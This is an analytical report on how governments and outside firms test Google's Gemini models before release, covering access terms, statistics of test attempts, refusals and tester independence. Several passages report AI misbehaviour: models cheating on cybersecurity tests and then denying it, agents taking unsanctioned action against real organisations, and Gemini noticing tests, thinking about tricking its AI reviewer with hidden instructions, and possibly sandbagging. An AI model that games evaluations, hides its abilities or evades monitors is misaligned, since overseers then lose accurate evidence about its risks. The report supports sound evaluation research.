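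### CAISI's agreement with Google DeepMind

CAISI, the American testing body, is part of the US standards agency NIST. On 5 May 2026 it announced an agreement with Google DeepMind and similar ones with Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives these main terms:

- CAISI can evaluate models before the public gets them, and again after release.
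- It can also carry out "targeted research" on what the models can do and on AI security.
- Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies.
- Tests can take place in classified environments.

Google signed its agreement with CAISI later than Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agreements date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI has since renegotiated those two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both came out before Google signed, but CAISI may still have tested them, since a company can share a model without a formal agreement. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but its announcement doesn't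 list the evaluations.

NIST says that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This statement is about developers in general, so it does not show that Google has done so. NIST also does not specify whether developers only switched off their filters or supplied helpful-only models. If Google did give CAISI a helpful-only Gemini, the government had deeper access than Google has disclosed for any private tester.

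The term on classified environments could matter as much. CAISI presumably can't send classified questions through Google's ordinary API, so it would need the model to run on computers approved for classified information. That might hide the questions from Google without the elaborate enclave that AVERI and Singapore's institute used. But NIST doesn't explain how the set-up works or say whether anyone has tested a Gemini model that way.

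CAISI's findings can lead to what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI can advise Google to fix something but can't order it to. The May announcement doesn't specify how long CAISI gets a model or who may publish the results. A developer can publish such details itself. OpenAI, for example, described how CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version to look for security flaws. A similar account of CAISI's work on one Gemini model would be more informative than the announcement.

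### The August 2026 framework for hacking tests

The US government has a second arrangement, which covers only cybersecurity. It goes back to "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. On 3 August, a White House official said the administration had settled the details of the tests, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026).

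The narrow subject is important for Gemini 4 Argon because Google's concerns about that model extended to biology. CAISI's agreement is about national security more broadly, so it could cover both biology and cybersecurity.

It isn't clear who runs the tests. *Trump signs AI innovation security executive order* says the order told a group led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, to develop them, but a post on a website for software developers is a weak source for such an important fact. CAISI's part in the framework is also uncertain, and The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* notes that the head of the American AI safety body had resigned after three months.

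The government can have a model for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, but the administration cut the period after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An agency that got the full 30 days would have 20 to 22 weekdays, about as long as the EU's code considers appropriate. But a developer could apparently offer less time, such as a week.

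Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* points out that nobody has defined when the 30 days start. This is a problem because a developer may have several checkpoints in the month before a launch. If the 30 days start with the first checkpoint, agencies could spend them testing a version that the developer then changes.

#### What happens after a bad result

No public rule covers what happens if a model turns out to be dangerously good at hacking. The framework is voluntary, so a developer could in principle release the model anyway.

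In practice, Google would be taking a risk if it did. The Standard reports that in June the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models. One reason, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, was a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, so the government was acting on a suspected weakness in the safeguards, not just the model's capabilities. OpenAI then limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request. Neither case involved Google, but both show that the government can stop or narrow a release without relying on the voluntary framework.

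Vague consequences may well make companies more careful, but they also leave outsiders unable to interpret a release. If Google releases a model after government testing, the agencies may have found nothing serious, raised objections that Google ignored, or run out of time.

Tech Policy Press proposes a fixed maximum testing period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government names a legal power to stop it and gives its reasons. This would make the outcome easier to interpret. It would also reward developers for answering testers' questions slowly, because that would use up the government's time, so the rule would need an exception for such delays.

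Chatham House raises a more basic objection, that restrictions just before release don't control the development of the models. Google's staff can use a model long before any agency's 30 days begin.

#### What is secret

The executive order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold that determines which models the framework covers. Officials share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order doesn't classify the framework document, but the White House has decided not to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and only the companies it invites can see the details. In August the administration was still discussing with companies how to disclose results, which metrics to use and when to start.

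The test questions have to stay secret to avoid contamination. There may be a case for hiding the threshold too, because an attacker could use it to work out which models are worth stealing. An attacker seems much less likely to benefit from knowing when the 30 days start or what happens after a bad result.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports criticism of the secrecy from people with opposing politics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a fellow's work on a proposal to add independent assessment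 and publish the criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the outsiders who get models early.

The White House consulted Google and other companies on the details of the framework, according to The Next Web. Google representatives also attended a meeting about it in August, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Google therefore probably knows the terms of the tests, which it may have helped to shape, but people who want to judge those tests don't know them.

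### US access to Gemini 4 Argon

CADE Project's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* notes that when the framework was new, the White House had not confirmed that any company would submit a model. The best evidence that Google submitted one came on 30 September, when it announced Argon. Hindustan Times reported that Google was working with the government's "voluntary process for pre-release model access". This phrase probably refers to the August framework, though it could also refer to CAISI's agreement.

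Outsiders can't check whether the framework applied to Argon, because the threshold is secret. Google's concern about Argon's cyber capabilities makes it likely that it did. The launch coverage doesn't say which agency had the model or which safeguards were on. Government testers may not have had the same unguarded version as the cyber defenders.

It is also unclear who got access first. RUSI reads the executive order as giving the US government an exclusive preview, before any other trusted partner. If Google provided one, American agencies had Argon before the cyber defenders got it on 30 September. But Google described the government's access that day as ongoing, so the agencies may have started only shortly before.

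Governments had probably finished testing Gemini 4 Argon by its wider release on 13 October, if Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* was right that Google would wait for them. But the article was paraphrasing Google, which may have promised less.

### The British terms

Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate, as Fortune reported in April 2025, and the agreement of December 2025 added research to this testing. Isaac and Larter list four things it includes:

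- access to Google's proprietary models, data and ideas, "to accelerate research progress"
- joint reports and publications
- more joint research on safety and security
- technical discussions

The research covers how to monitor a model's chain of thought, models that follow instructions correctly but still harm people's wellbeing, and the effect of AI on jobs. The two sides plan to study the effect on jobs by simulating real work.

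None of this sets terms for testing a model before release. The "joint reports" are about shared research, so they don't give the institute a right to publish what it finds in an unreleased Gemini. Isaac and Larter also don't say how long the institute gets a model, whether the safeguards are off or whether Google can see the institute's questions.

The agreement suggests that some of the institute's staff see more than an ordinary tester would, because it's hard to do research on monitoring a model's reasoning without reading that reasoning in full. This doesn't necessarily mean that the institute's testers get the same material in the weeks before a release.

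Isaac and Larter name private testers of Gemini 3, but say only that the institute tests Google's "most capable models". Those probably include Gemini 3, though the post does not give the date the institute received it. The only public confirmation of testing for Argon is the British minister's statement in October that it was under way.

The UK AI Security Institute has published relatively little about the models it tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of results, is its first public analysis of the trends it has observed. A report on trends can show how quickly AI systems are improving without showing whether a particular Gemini model was safe to release. Isaac and Larter do not cite any institute result on a Gemini model, named or unnamed.

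The UK AI Security Institute is sometimes more specific. With CAISI, it published an assessment of the hacking skills of a named Chinese model, Kimi K3. It has also disclosed that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during one of its routine cybersecurity tests. So government testers can have accidents like Irregular's, but the institute chose to publish an incident report.

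### Which government tests first?

In late September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, which makes it fairly reliable.

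The White House dropped the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's story on the reversal. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* adds that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the reversal.

The dates overlap with Argon's release:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
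|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without giving it to UK AISI |
| Late September | Politico reports the White House's request |
| 30 September | Google gives Argon to its cyber defenders |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed the request |
| Probably 12 October | Narayan says that UK AISI is testing Argon |
| 13 October | Google releases Argon to paying customers |

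The reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request, and none states that anyone asked Google. But some don't rule out other recipients. LBC, for instance, writes of "major companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI". A senior American official also told Politico that testing at home first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Taken literally, that would include Argon, though an official defending a decision may speak loosely.

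Knowing whether Google received the request and complied with it would help explain when UK AISI got Argon. If Google never received the request, it could have given the institute the model in September. If it did receive the request and complied, the institute had to wait until the American testers had finished or the White House changed its mind. In the worst case, the institute then had a couple of days with the model before paying customers could use it. Public information doesn't rule out either possibility.

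Anthropic's conduct is a poor guide to what Google did. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) dates the request to the end of September and says that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 afterwards. But Mythos 5.1 had come out on 1 September, so either the request was made earlier or Anthropic had another reason. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a simpler explanation from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, who wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had told the institute nobody outside the United States had the model. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the American policy, if it already existed, didn't keep every new model from the British.

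### Are governments better placed than private testers?

Taxpayers fund CAISI and UK AISI, while Google paid at least some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's private testers. Neither institute has to worry about losing Google's next contract over a harsh finding.

Governments can also run tests that most private firms can't, because they have staff cleared to handle classified information about biological weapons or cyberattacks. These staff can check whether a model knows things that a private tester isn't allowed to ask about. Google also has more reason to listen to the US government than to a small company in London or Tel Aviv, because the government has shown that it can interfere with a release.

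But governments have their own interests. NIST describes CAISI as the industry's main contact in the US government, and says the agreements help officials understand "the state of international AI competition". An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead of China's might prefer to settle a problem with Google quietly. Isaac and Larter describe Google's work with UK AISI as part of a broader collaboration with the British government, which gives Britain a similar incentive.

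The institutes also have little recourse if a developer refuses them access. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI and then released it to its partners anyway. Private testers have equally little recourse, but they have less reason to worry that a foreign government will intervene. For a few weeks, Britain's access to American models depended on a decision by the US government, and it changed again when the US government changed that decision.

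The public learns little from either kind of tester. Private firms may have to keep quiet because of a contract with Google, and officials may have to because the tests are secret. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. If the task force enforces this, the US government should hear directly from Google the next time a Gemini model breaks into a real company during a test, but the public may still learn of it only after a newspaper asks.

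## What can testers conclude under these conditions?

If a tester sees a Gemini model break into a simulated network, they know that this version of the model can do it with the tools it had. A failed attempt shows much less, because the tester may have used a poor prompt, stopped too early or received a version that declines to try. Failure is good evidence that the model lacks the skill only if the tester tested so thoroughly that a model with the skill would probably have shown it.

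The difference matters because Google uses outside results largely as evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities. It released Gemini 3 Pro on the grounds that the model had not reached any CCL, and it said the outside findings had informed that judgment. The main danger is that a model has a dangerous ability nobody detects, which Charnock and colleagues call a false negative.

### Successes need checking too

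Even a successful result can mislead testers. Google counted 11 hard cybersecurity challenges as solved by Gemini 3 Pro, but the model solved two of them through shortcuts the designers hadn't intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and kept both in the total. That was the cautious choice, but a tester who looked only at the scores wouldn't have known that Google had to decide whether to count them.

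*AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that UK AISI put five leading AI models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating. Some looked up answers online, and others probed the evaluation software or targeted systems unrelated to the task. When the institute asked the models about it afterwards, they admitted cheating less than half the time. Stronger models didn't cheat more than weaker ones, so a high rate of cheating isn't a sign of high ability.

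A tester therefore has to read how the model reached its answer before counting it as a success. That takes time, so a short access window weakens positive results a little, as well as negative ones.

A success also doesn't show that the model is reliable. Google's rule that one successful attempt is enough makes sense for something an attacker can retry in private, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. But inside a real company's network, dozens of failed attempts would probably set off an alarm.

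### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent of one another. The chance that a tester sees at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

because (1 − *p*) is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that all of them do. The results for a few values are:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 75 attempts | 200 attempts |
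|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 78% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 31% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 7% | 18% |

If a model succeeds at a challenge 2% of the time, a tester who makes ten attempts will usually see only failures. Google made 75 attempts at each challenge with Gemini 3 Pro, down from 100 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a 2% success rate, all 75 attempts would still fail about one time in five.

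Testers can use the same numbers to work out how far failures should change their minds. A tester who starts out thinking the model is equally likely to have or lack this 2% skill should be only 55% confident that it lacks the skill after ten failures in a row. That confidence should rise to 82% after 75 failures and 98% after 200.

Testers can also use a run of *n* failures to estimate the highest success rate, *p*, that is still plausible. They set the chance of *n* failures in a row at 5% and solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper bound with 95% confidence. Google's tests of stealth used 50 attempts, and a model that fails all 50 could still have a success rate of up to about 6%.

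Gemini 3 Pro's failure on all 13 of the newer cybersecurity challenges is stronger evidence than that, if Google made 75 attempts at each of them too. For any single challenge, the rule still allows a success rate of up to 4%. But together the 13 challenges would make 975 attempts without a success, so the average success rate across them was probably below about 0.3%. Google therefore had good reason to conclude that the model couldn't carry out attacks of this kind in general, but less reason to rule out a rare success on a particular challenge.

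The roughly 75,000 prompts on extremism and related subjects are a much larger sample. If every answer had been harmless, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers would have been 0.004%, or one in 25,000. The testers found a "low" rate, not zero, so that bound doesn't apply to Gemini 3 Pro, but it shows that sample size wasn't the problem.

The classification model that counted the harmful answers is a more likely source of error. Suppose, hypothetically, that 75 answers were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand. It would add about 75 false alarms and double the apparent rate of harmful answers. Subject experts had validated the testers' classifier, but Google didn't publish its error rate. The prompts may also have included many variations on a smaller number of questions, which would have given the testers less information than the same number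 of distinct questions. Someone who wants extremist material can also keep rephrasing a request until something works, so the average over a fixed list of prompts is weak evidence of what that person could get.

All of these calculations assume independent attempts. If the model fails because it lacks a tool, it will fail the 200th attempt for the same reason as the first, and the tester will mistake a fault in the set-up for a limit of the model. Google automatically checked its own agent tests for 12 kinds of failure, including broken tool calls and error messages from the test environment. An outside team has to find such faults during its access window. Charnock and colleagues argue for longer windows partly to give testers time to find these faults, repeat tests and design new ones for the model.

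#### What a quota does to the result

A limited quota can weaken a test by restricting how many attempts a tester can make at each challenge in the time available. For example, a tester might have 50 challenges, two hours per attempt and a quota that allows ten attempts to run at once (all invented numbers). Ten attempts at each challenge would take 100 hours of continuous running, or just over four days. Seventy-five attempts at each would take 750 hours, or about a month.

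A tester with three weeks would have to drop some challenges or make fewer attempts at each. If a model solves a challenge in 2% of attempts, cutting the number of attempts to ten lowers the chance of seeing at least one success from 78% to 18%. The tester might still truthfully report that the model solved none of the challenges. Readers need to know the number of attempts to distinguish this from the same result after more attempts, and Google doesn't give that number for any outside test of agents.

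Comparing two checkpoints takes even more attempts. To detect a rise in a behaviour's rate from 1% to 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 attempts on each version, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of catching a real change. A short round of extra tests on the final model could reveal a large gain in ability, but it would probably miss a doubling in the rate of a rare behaviour.

### Refusals and vague answers

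More attempts don't help much if the model refuses some of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time when it tries, but refuses 40% of attempts. Its score is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. A model that never refuses and succeeds 18% of the time gets the same score. So does a much more dangerous model that succeeds 60% of the time when it tries, but refuses 70% of attempts.

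If the refusals are obvious, the tester can leave them out and divide 18 by 60 to recover the true figure of 30%. This works only if the model refuses more or less at random. Models are trained to refuse the most dangerous requests most often, so the tester has the least data on the tasks that matter most, and none on tasks the model always refuses.

Refusals also make rare skills harder to find. If a model would succeed in 2% of attempts without refusals but refuses 40% of the time, it succeeds in only 1.2% of attempts, and the chance of seeing at least one success in 75 attempts drops from 78% to 60%. Safety filters, if they are on, reduce that chance further.

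Vague answers are harder to deal with because they don't look like refusals. Google treats an answer as a violation if it gives concrete help with an attack, and as acceptable if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. A model that has learned this rule well will answer a question about a dangerous chemical accurately but without much detail. Outside testers found this pattern in Gemini 3 Pro, whose answers on chemical and biological weapons lacked the detail and novelty that would have made them useful to people without training.

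That finding could mean the model doesn't know the details, or that it has learned not to give them, which is much less reassuring. Testing a helpful-only version would have shown which, but Google doesn't mention using one, even in its own tests. Access to the model's reasoning would have helped too. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers can use it to distinguish the model's true limits from refusals or performance that only looks poor.

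Google says that internal and external red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) continually try to get past its safeguards with jailbreaks. But it gives no results from the external teams, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone broke the safeguards or how much effort it took.

### When the model suspects a test

Gemini 3 Pro sometimes noticed that its surroundings were artificial. Google printed extracts from the model's reasoning in an appendix to its safety report on the model. In one test, the model saw that an email it had just sent had the wrong time, guessed that this was "a simulation artifact" and continued without mentioning it. In another, it wondered whether the reviewer checking its work was an AI model that it could trick with hidden instructions. During training, it suspected that a long conversation was testing whether it remembered the first instruction.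 When situations seemed contradictory or impossible, it sometimes became emotional, and in one case wrote "My trust in reality is fading".

The worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, for example to avoid being flagged as dangerous. Google ran automated checks for this in every risk area, and people also read transcripts from the tests on AI research and misalignment. Google found no sandbagging. In one stealth test, the model considered giving up its secret goal and used the word "sandbag" for this, but it kept pursuing the goal.

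Google's check for sandbagging depends on the model writing down what it is doing. Google believes that Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning is accurate on tasks hard enough to require reasoning, partly because training didn't reward the model for hiding its thoughts. This is plausible, but in UK AISI's results on cheating, models often cheated without any sign of it in their reasoning. Google also doesn't say how many transcripts it checked. By the rule of three, finding no sandbagging in 300 transcripts would still be consistent with an overall rate of up to about 1%, even if the readers never missed a case.

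A model's silence about being tested can also mislead. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* suggests that models may mention being tested most often when they are smart enough to notice a test but not smart enough to keep quiet about it. If so, a later Gemini model that never mentions tests might be worse at spotting them or better at hiding that it has spotted them. The same commentary cites Gemini 3 Pro as a model whose training in this area went badly wrong, so how often it mentions tests may not be a good measure of its intelligence.

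Thezvi reports that test awareness is much higher in Gemini 4 Argon, and found evidence both for and against the idea that it affects the results. In Google's Argon safety report, the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has a section of less than a page called "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". The parts on cybersecurity and manipulation have no section of that name, though both have one on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best.

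Anthropic has the same problem with its own models. It thinks they may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic says a model might underperform because it tends to avoid behaving dishonestly, even in a test that calls for it, or in order to be deployed or escape monitoring.

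#### Why deception tests suffer most

A model that recognises a chemistry exam can deliberately score lower than it otherwise would, but it can't score higher, because recognising the exam doesn't add to its knowledge of chemistry. A careful tester has some chance of noticing the deliberate failure, because it is suspicious for a model to do well on harmless chemistry and unusually badly on closely related dangerous chemistry.

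Deception tests are different because they measure what a model does when it thinks it could misbehave without being caught. If the model realises that researchers are watching, the test can no longer measure this. This spoils the result even if the model has no hidden plan, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both behave well, and the tester couldn't tell them apart.

For example, suppose a model deceives people in 10% of real situations of a certain kind but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 70% of tests. The tester will measure a rate of 3% instead of 10%. More attempts won't correct this error and will only make the tester more confident in the wrong number.

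Test awareness can also make a model look more deceptive than it is. A model that takes a scenario for a puzzle may deceive a fictional user because that seems to be the point of the exercise. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned a bit like this when Google gave it a faulty calculator in one test. It considered following the wrong results because it thought "these environments" usually call for that. So the outside testers' finding of a "substantial propensity" for deception may overstate how much deception ordinary users would encounter. Google doesn't say whether those testers checked for test awareness.

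Google dismissed the risk of severe harm from that deception because the model was bad at stealth and at understanding its own situation. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, the paper by Phuong and colleagues that those tests come from, claims that a model that fails them "very likely isn't capable of successfully scheming in deployment". This assumes that the model tried its best. A model with a hidden aim would have good reason to fail deliberately, but it would first have to work out that it was being tested and what failing would achieve. A model that is truly poor at understanding its situation can't do that reliably.

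The argument was therefore fairly safe for Gemini 3 Pro, which also made a real attempt at the stealth tests and even plotted against its reviewer. It is less safe for Argon, because Google can't rule out that it is approaching the threshold for stealth and situational awareness. As models get better at these skills, failing the tests becomes weaker evidence that they lack them.

#### More realistic tests

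One remedy is to make tests so realistic that there are no signs of a test for the model to notice. Google researchers tried this in *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*. They gave Gemini coding tasks in Google's real internal code for alignment research (work on making models do what their developers intend). The tasks themselves gave the model a chance to sabotage a safeguard, such as the monitor that reads its reasoning, and the researchers didn't plant any weaknesses in the code. They call these tests honeypots, after the decoy systems that security teams use to attract hackers.

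An outside tester would struggle to copy this without access to Google's internal code. In the discussion of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, one of the researchers compared the work with a UK AISI study in which Claude models spontaneously recognised tests more often. The researcher expected part of the difference to come from the code, since the institute had adapted outside code to resemble Anthropic's, and part from Claude being better than Gemini at recognising tests. This was a guess, but it fits the broader problem that outsiders have the hardest time building a convincing test for deception, even though readers would most like to hear from them about it.

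The researchers counted only the cases in which Gemini raised the possibility of a test unprompted. They could also have shown the model two transcripts, told it that one was a test and asked which. They thought this would produce higher numbers but might overstate the problem, because a test is much easier to pick out when you know there is one.

### What agreement with Google's own tests is worth

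Google says the outside results on weapons, cybersecurity and AI research were consistent with its internal ones. Such agreement counts as independent confirmation only if the two sets of tests could have gone wrong for different reasons.

Suppose Google's test and an outsider's each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability (again, these numbers are invented). If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time, and two negative results are much stronger evidence than one. Now suppose half of each test's misses have a common cause, such as a trained refusal that neither team can get past. Both tests will then miss the ability about 11% of the time, nearly three times as often.

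The outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro used their own methods, which counts in favour of treating their results as independent confirmation of Google's. In the weapons tests, though, both Google and the outside testers used an earlier version of the model. Both reported that its answers lacked detail, but if that version still had its trained refusals, both would have received the same vague answers. Their agreement therefore doesn't show whether the model lacked the detailed knowledge or only left it out of its answers.

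In cybersecurity, Google also tested the final version, so the agreement there covers more than one stage of the model's development. But Google developed its own challenges with another company, which it doesn't name. The agreement is stronger evidence if a different company ran the outside tests, because the same company could have brought the same assumptions about what a serious attack looks like to both sets of tests.

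It's also hard to see what outside findings would have counted as inconsistent with Google's own. The outside testers found the model quicker than people at some tasks and weaker on hard ones, which fits almost any score Google might have got. Google's own team made the comparison, and Google doesn't say that it set a standard beforehand. The comparison would be stronger if both sides wrote down what they expected before seeing each other's results, including what would change Google's mind.

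Anthropic and OpenAI handled this differently when they tested each other's public models, each using its own in-house tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI published its own at the same time. Readers could compare the two accounts without relying on either company's word that the results were consistent.

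An outside test can be better evidence of safety than even a perfect internal one if the developer hasn't adjusted the model's training to pass it. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that if a developer runs the same tests on many snapshots of a model and keeps adjusting the training until most of them pass, the released model is bound to pass. The pass is then poor evidence that the model is safe. This criticism was about Anthropic. Google hasn't said that it trains its models this way, but it did run many of its tests on several versions of Gemini 3 Pro.

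An outside test that Google has never seen can't have shaped the training, so a good result on it means more. This holds only while the questions stay secret and Google doesn't train the model to pass that test.

Outside testers' findings can be more informative when they disagree with Google's than when they agree. Google learned something from the outside work on deception that its internal tests of stealth weren't designed to measure. If outside testers only confirmed what Google already believed, readers would have reason to wonder whether the testers had enough freedom, time or access to find anything else.

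### Which claims hold up?

The table applies these arguments to claims that someone might make about Gemini 3 Pro on the basis of its outside tests.

| Claim | Do the tests support it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tested version acted deceptively in some test situations | Yes | Testers observed it |
| The tested version did some cybersecurity tasks faster than people | Yes, if the testers checked for shortcuts | Testers observed it |
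| The tested version rarely gave overtly harmful answers to prompts like the testers' | In part | The sample was large, but Google published no rate, classifier error or filter settings |
| The tested version could give untrained people little help with chemical or biological weapons | In part | Trained refusals could explain the missing detail |
| Outside testers independently confirmed Google's results | In part | They used their own methods, but may have shared Google's blind spots |
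| The released version was about as capable as the tested one | In part | Google compared the two but didn't publish the difference |
| The released version was no more deceptive than the tested one | No | Google reports no repeat of the deception tests |
| The model would be safe without its trained refusals | No | Google mentions no helpful-only version |
| The safety filters would stop a determined attacker | No | Google published no results from outside attacks on them |
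| The model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test | No | It sometimes recognised artificial surroundings, and testers can't count the times it kept quiet |

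## Can the testers' independence be judged from outside?

Google wrote in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the outside testing "is independent of Google". The one reason it gave was that the testers used their own methods. But a tester with full control over its methods can still depend on Google, for example if Google picks it, pays it, grades its findings and decides whether to hire it again.

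Google gave a detailed account of these arrangements to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI companies on how much they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, from December 2025, prints Google's answers about Gemini 2.5 Pro next to the graders' scores. (CRFM is Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models.) Together with the other public evidence, the answers give this picture:

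| Part of independence | What the evidence shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Google picks testers for their expertise | Asserted only by Google |
| Payment | Google pays them for their time | Asserted only by Google; amounts undisclosed |
| Method | Testers design their own tests and discuss them with Google's experts | Asserted only by Google |
| Interpretation | Google's experts rate how severe the findings are | Asserted only by Google |
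| Publication | Google publishes its own summaries | Known from the summaries; testers' right to publish undisclosed |
| Repeat business | Google has named the same three firms twice | Partly known; contracts undisclosed |

Google has little reason to claim falsely that it pays testers or grades their findings, because both make the testing look less independent. Its claim that testers choose their own methods is in its favour, so a tester's confirmation of that claim would be more useful. Google repeated its claims about selection and method for Gemini 3 Pro, but didn't mention payment in its account of that model's outside tests.

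### Selection

Google says it chose the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro for their expertise, and that they included companies and civil society groups.

It makes sense to choose testers for their expertise, since few people know enough about virology or nuclear weapons to test a model's knowledge of them. But a developer could also get milder results without interfering in the tests, by choosing firms that tend to be lenient or by hiring nobody to test an awkward subject. There is no public evidence that Google did either. To rule it out, outsiders would need to know which groups Google considered and whether it has ever dropped one after a harsh report.

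Researchers whom Google hasn't hired can apply for free credits to use its models through the Gemini Academic Program, and evaluation is one of the subjects Google wants to support. The index gave Google a point for explaining how to apply. Google grants and withdraws the credits at its own discretion, so it selects these researchers as well as the testers it hires. Anyone it turns down can still pay to use a released model.

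### Payment and repeat business

Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's testers worked full-time and others part-time, and Google says it paid them for the hours they spent. This is better than paying for a result, because the fee doesn't depend on whether the findings are good or bad. It also lets small organisations take part, since few of them could work unpaid for weeks.

Google has been more open than its competitors about whether it paid outside testers. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight companies' arrangements for outside testing, only Google's entry shows whether the testers were paid. The testers of GPT-5 and Claude may still have been paid.

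The hope of being hired again probably harms a tester's independence more than a single fee does. Google hasn't disclosed how often it rehires testers, but it named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis in connection with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3, so they probably worked with Google more than once.

Using the same testing firm again has advantages, because the firm already knows the previous Gemini's quirks and can rerun the same tests on the new model to see what has changed. But a firm that earns much of its income from Google may soften a report to keep the work. Outsiders can't estimate this risk without knowing what share of each firm's income comes from Google. The Future of Life Institute lists Apollo as a tester of both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Apollo at least works with other developers. Even so, a firm that works with three large developers may worry that embarrassing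 one will put off the other two.

Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and most investors accept the result. They can do so because accountants are influenced by more than payment. The accounting firm signs its opinion, so everyone knows who is responsible. It follows professional standards that its client didn't write, and a regulator can fine it or bar it from auditing. These protections sometimes fail, as they did at Enron, but investors knew that Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's accounts, and the firm collapsed after the scandal.

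Google doesn't refer readers to any report signed by Gemini's private testers, or mention any professional standard that binds them. So the comparison with accountants is a good answer to objections about payment, but it makes the testers' anonymity harder to defend.

### Method and interpretation

Google says the testers designed their own methods. This is plausible because, by Google's account, the methods varied widely, and they would probably have been more uniform if Google had dictated them.

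Their freedom still had limits. A team can't choose to fine-tune a model if Google offers only black-box access. Google's experts were also "on hand to discuss methodology and findings throughout the testing process". Outsiders can't tell whether these conversations, like the regular meetings during the Gemini 1.5 Pro tests, only prevented technical mistakes or also softened findings before the testers wrote them down.

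Google told Stanford CRFM that the testers wrote their reports independently, but the Future of Life Institute's entry describes Google's experts as "writing reports internally". Both can be true if each group of testers wrote a report for Google and Google's staff then used all of these to write their own. In that case, independent reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro exist, but readers of Google's documents have seen only Google's account of them.

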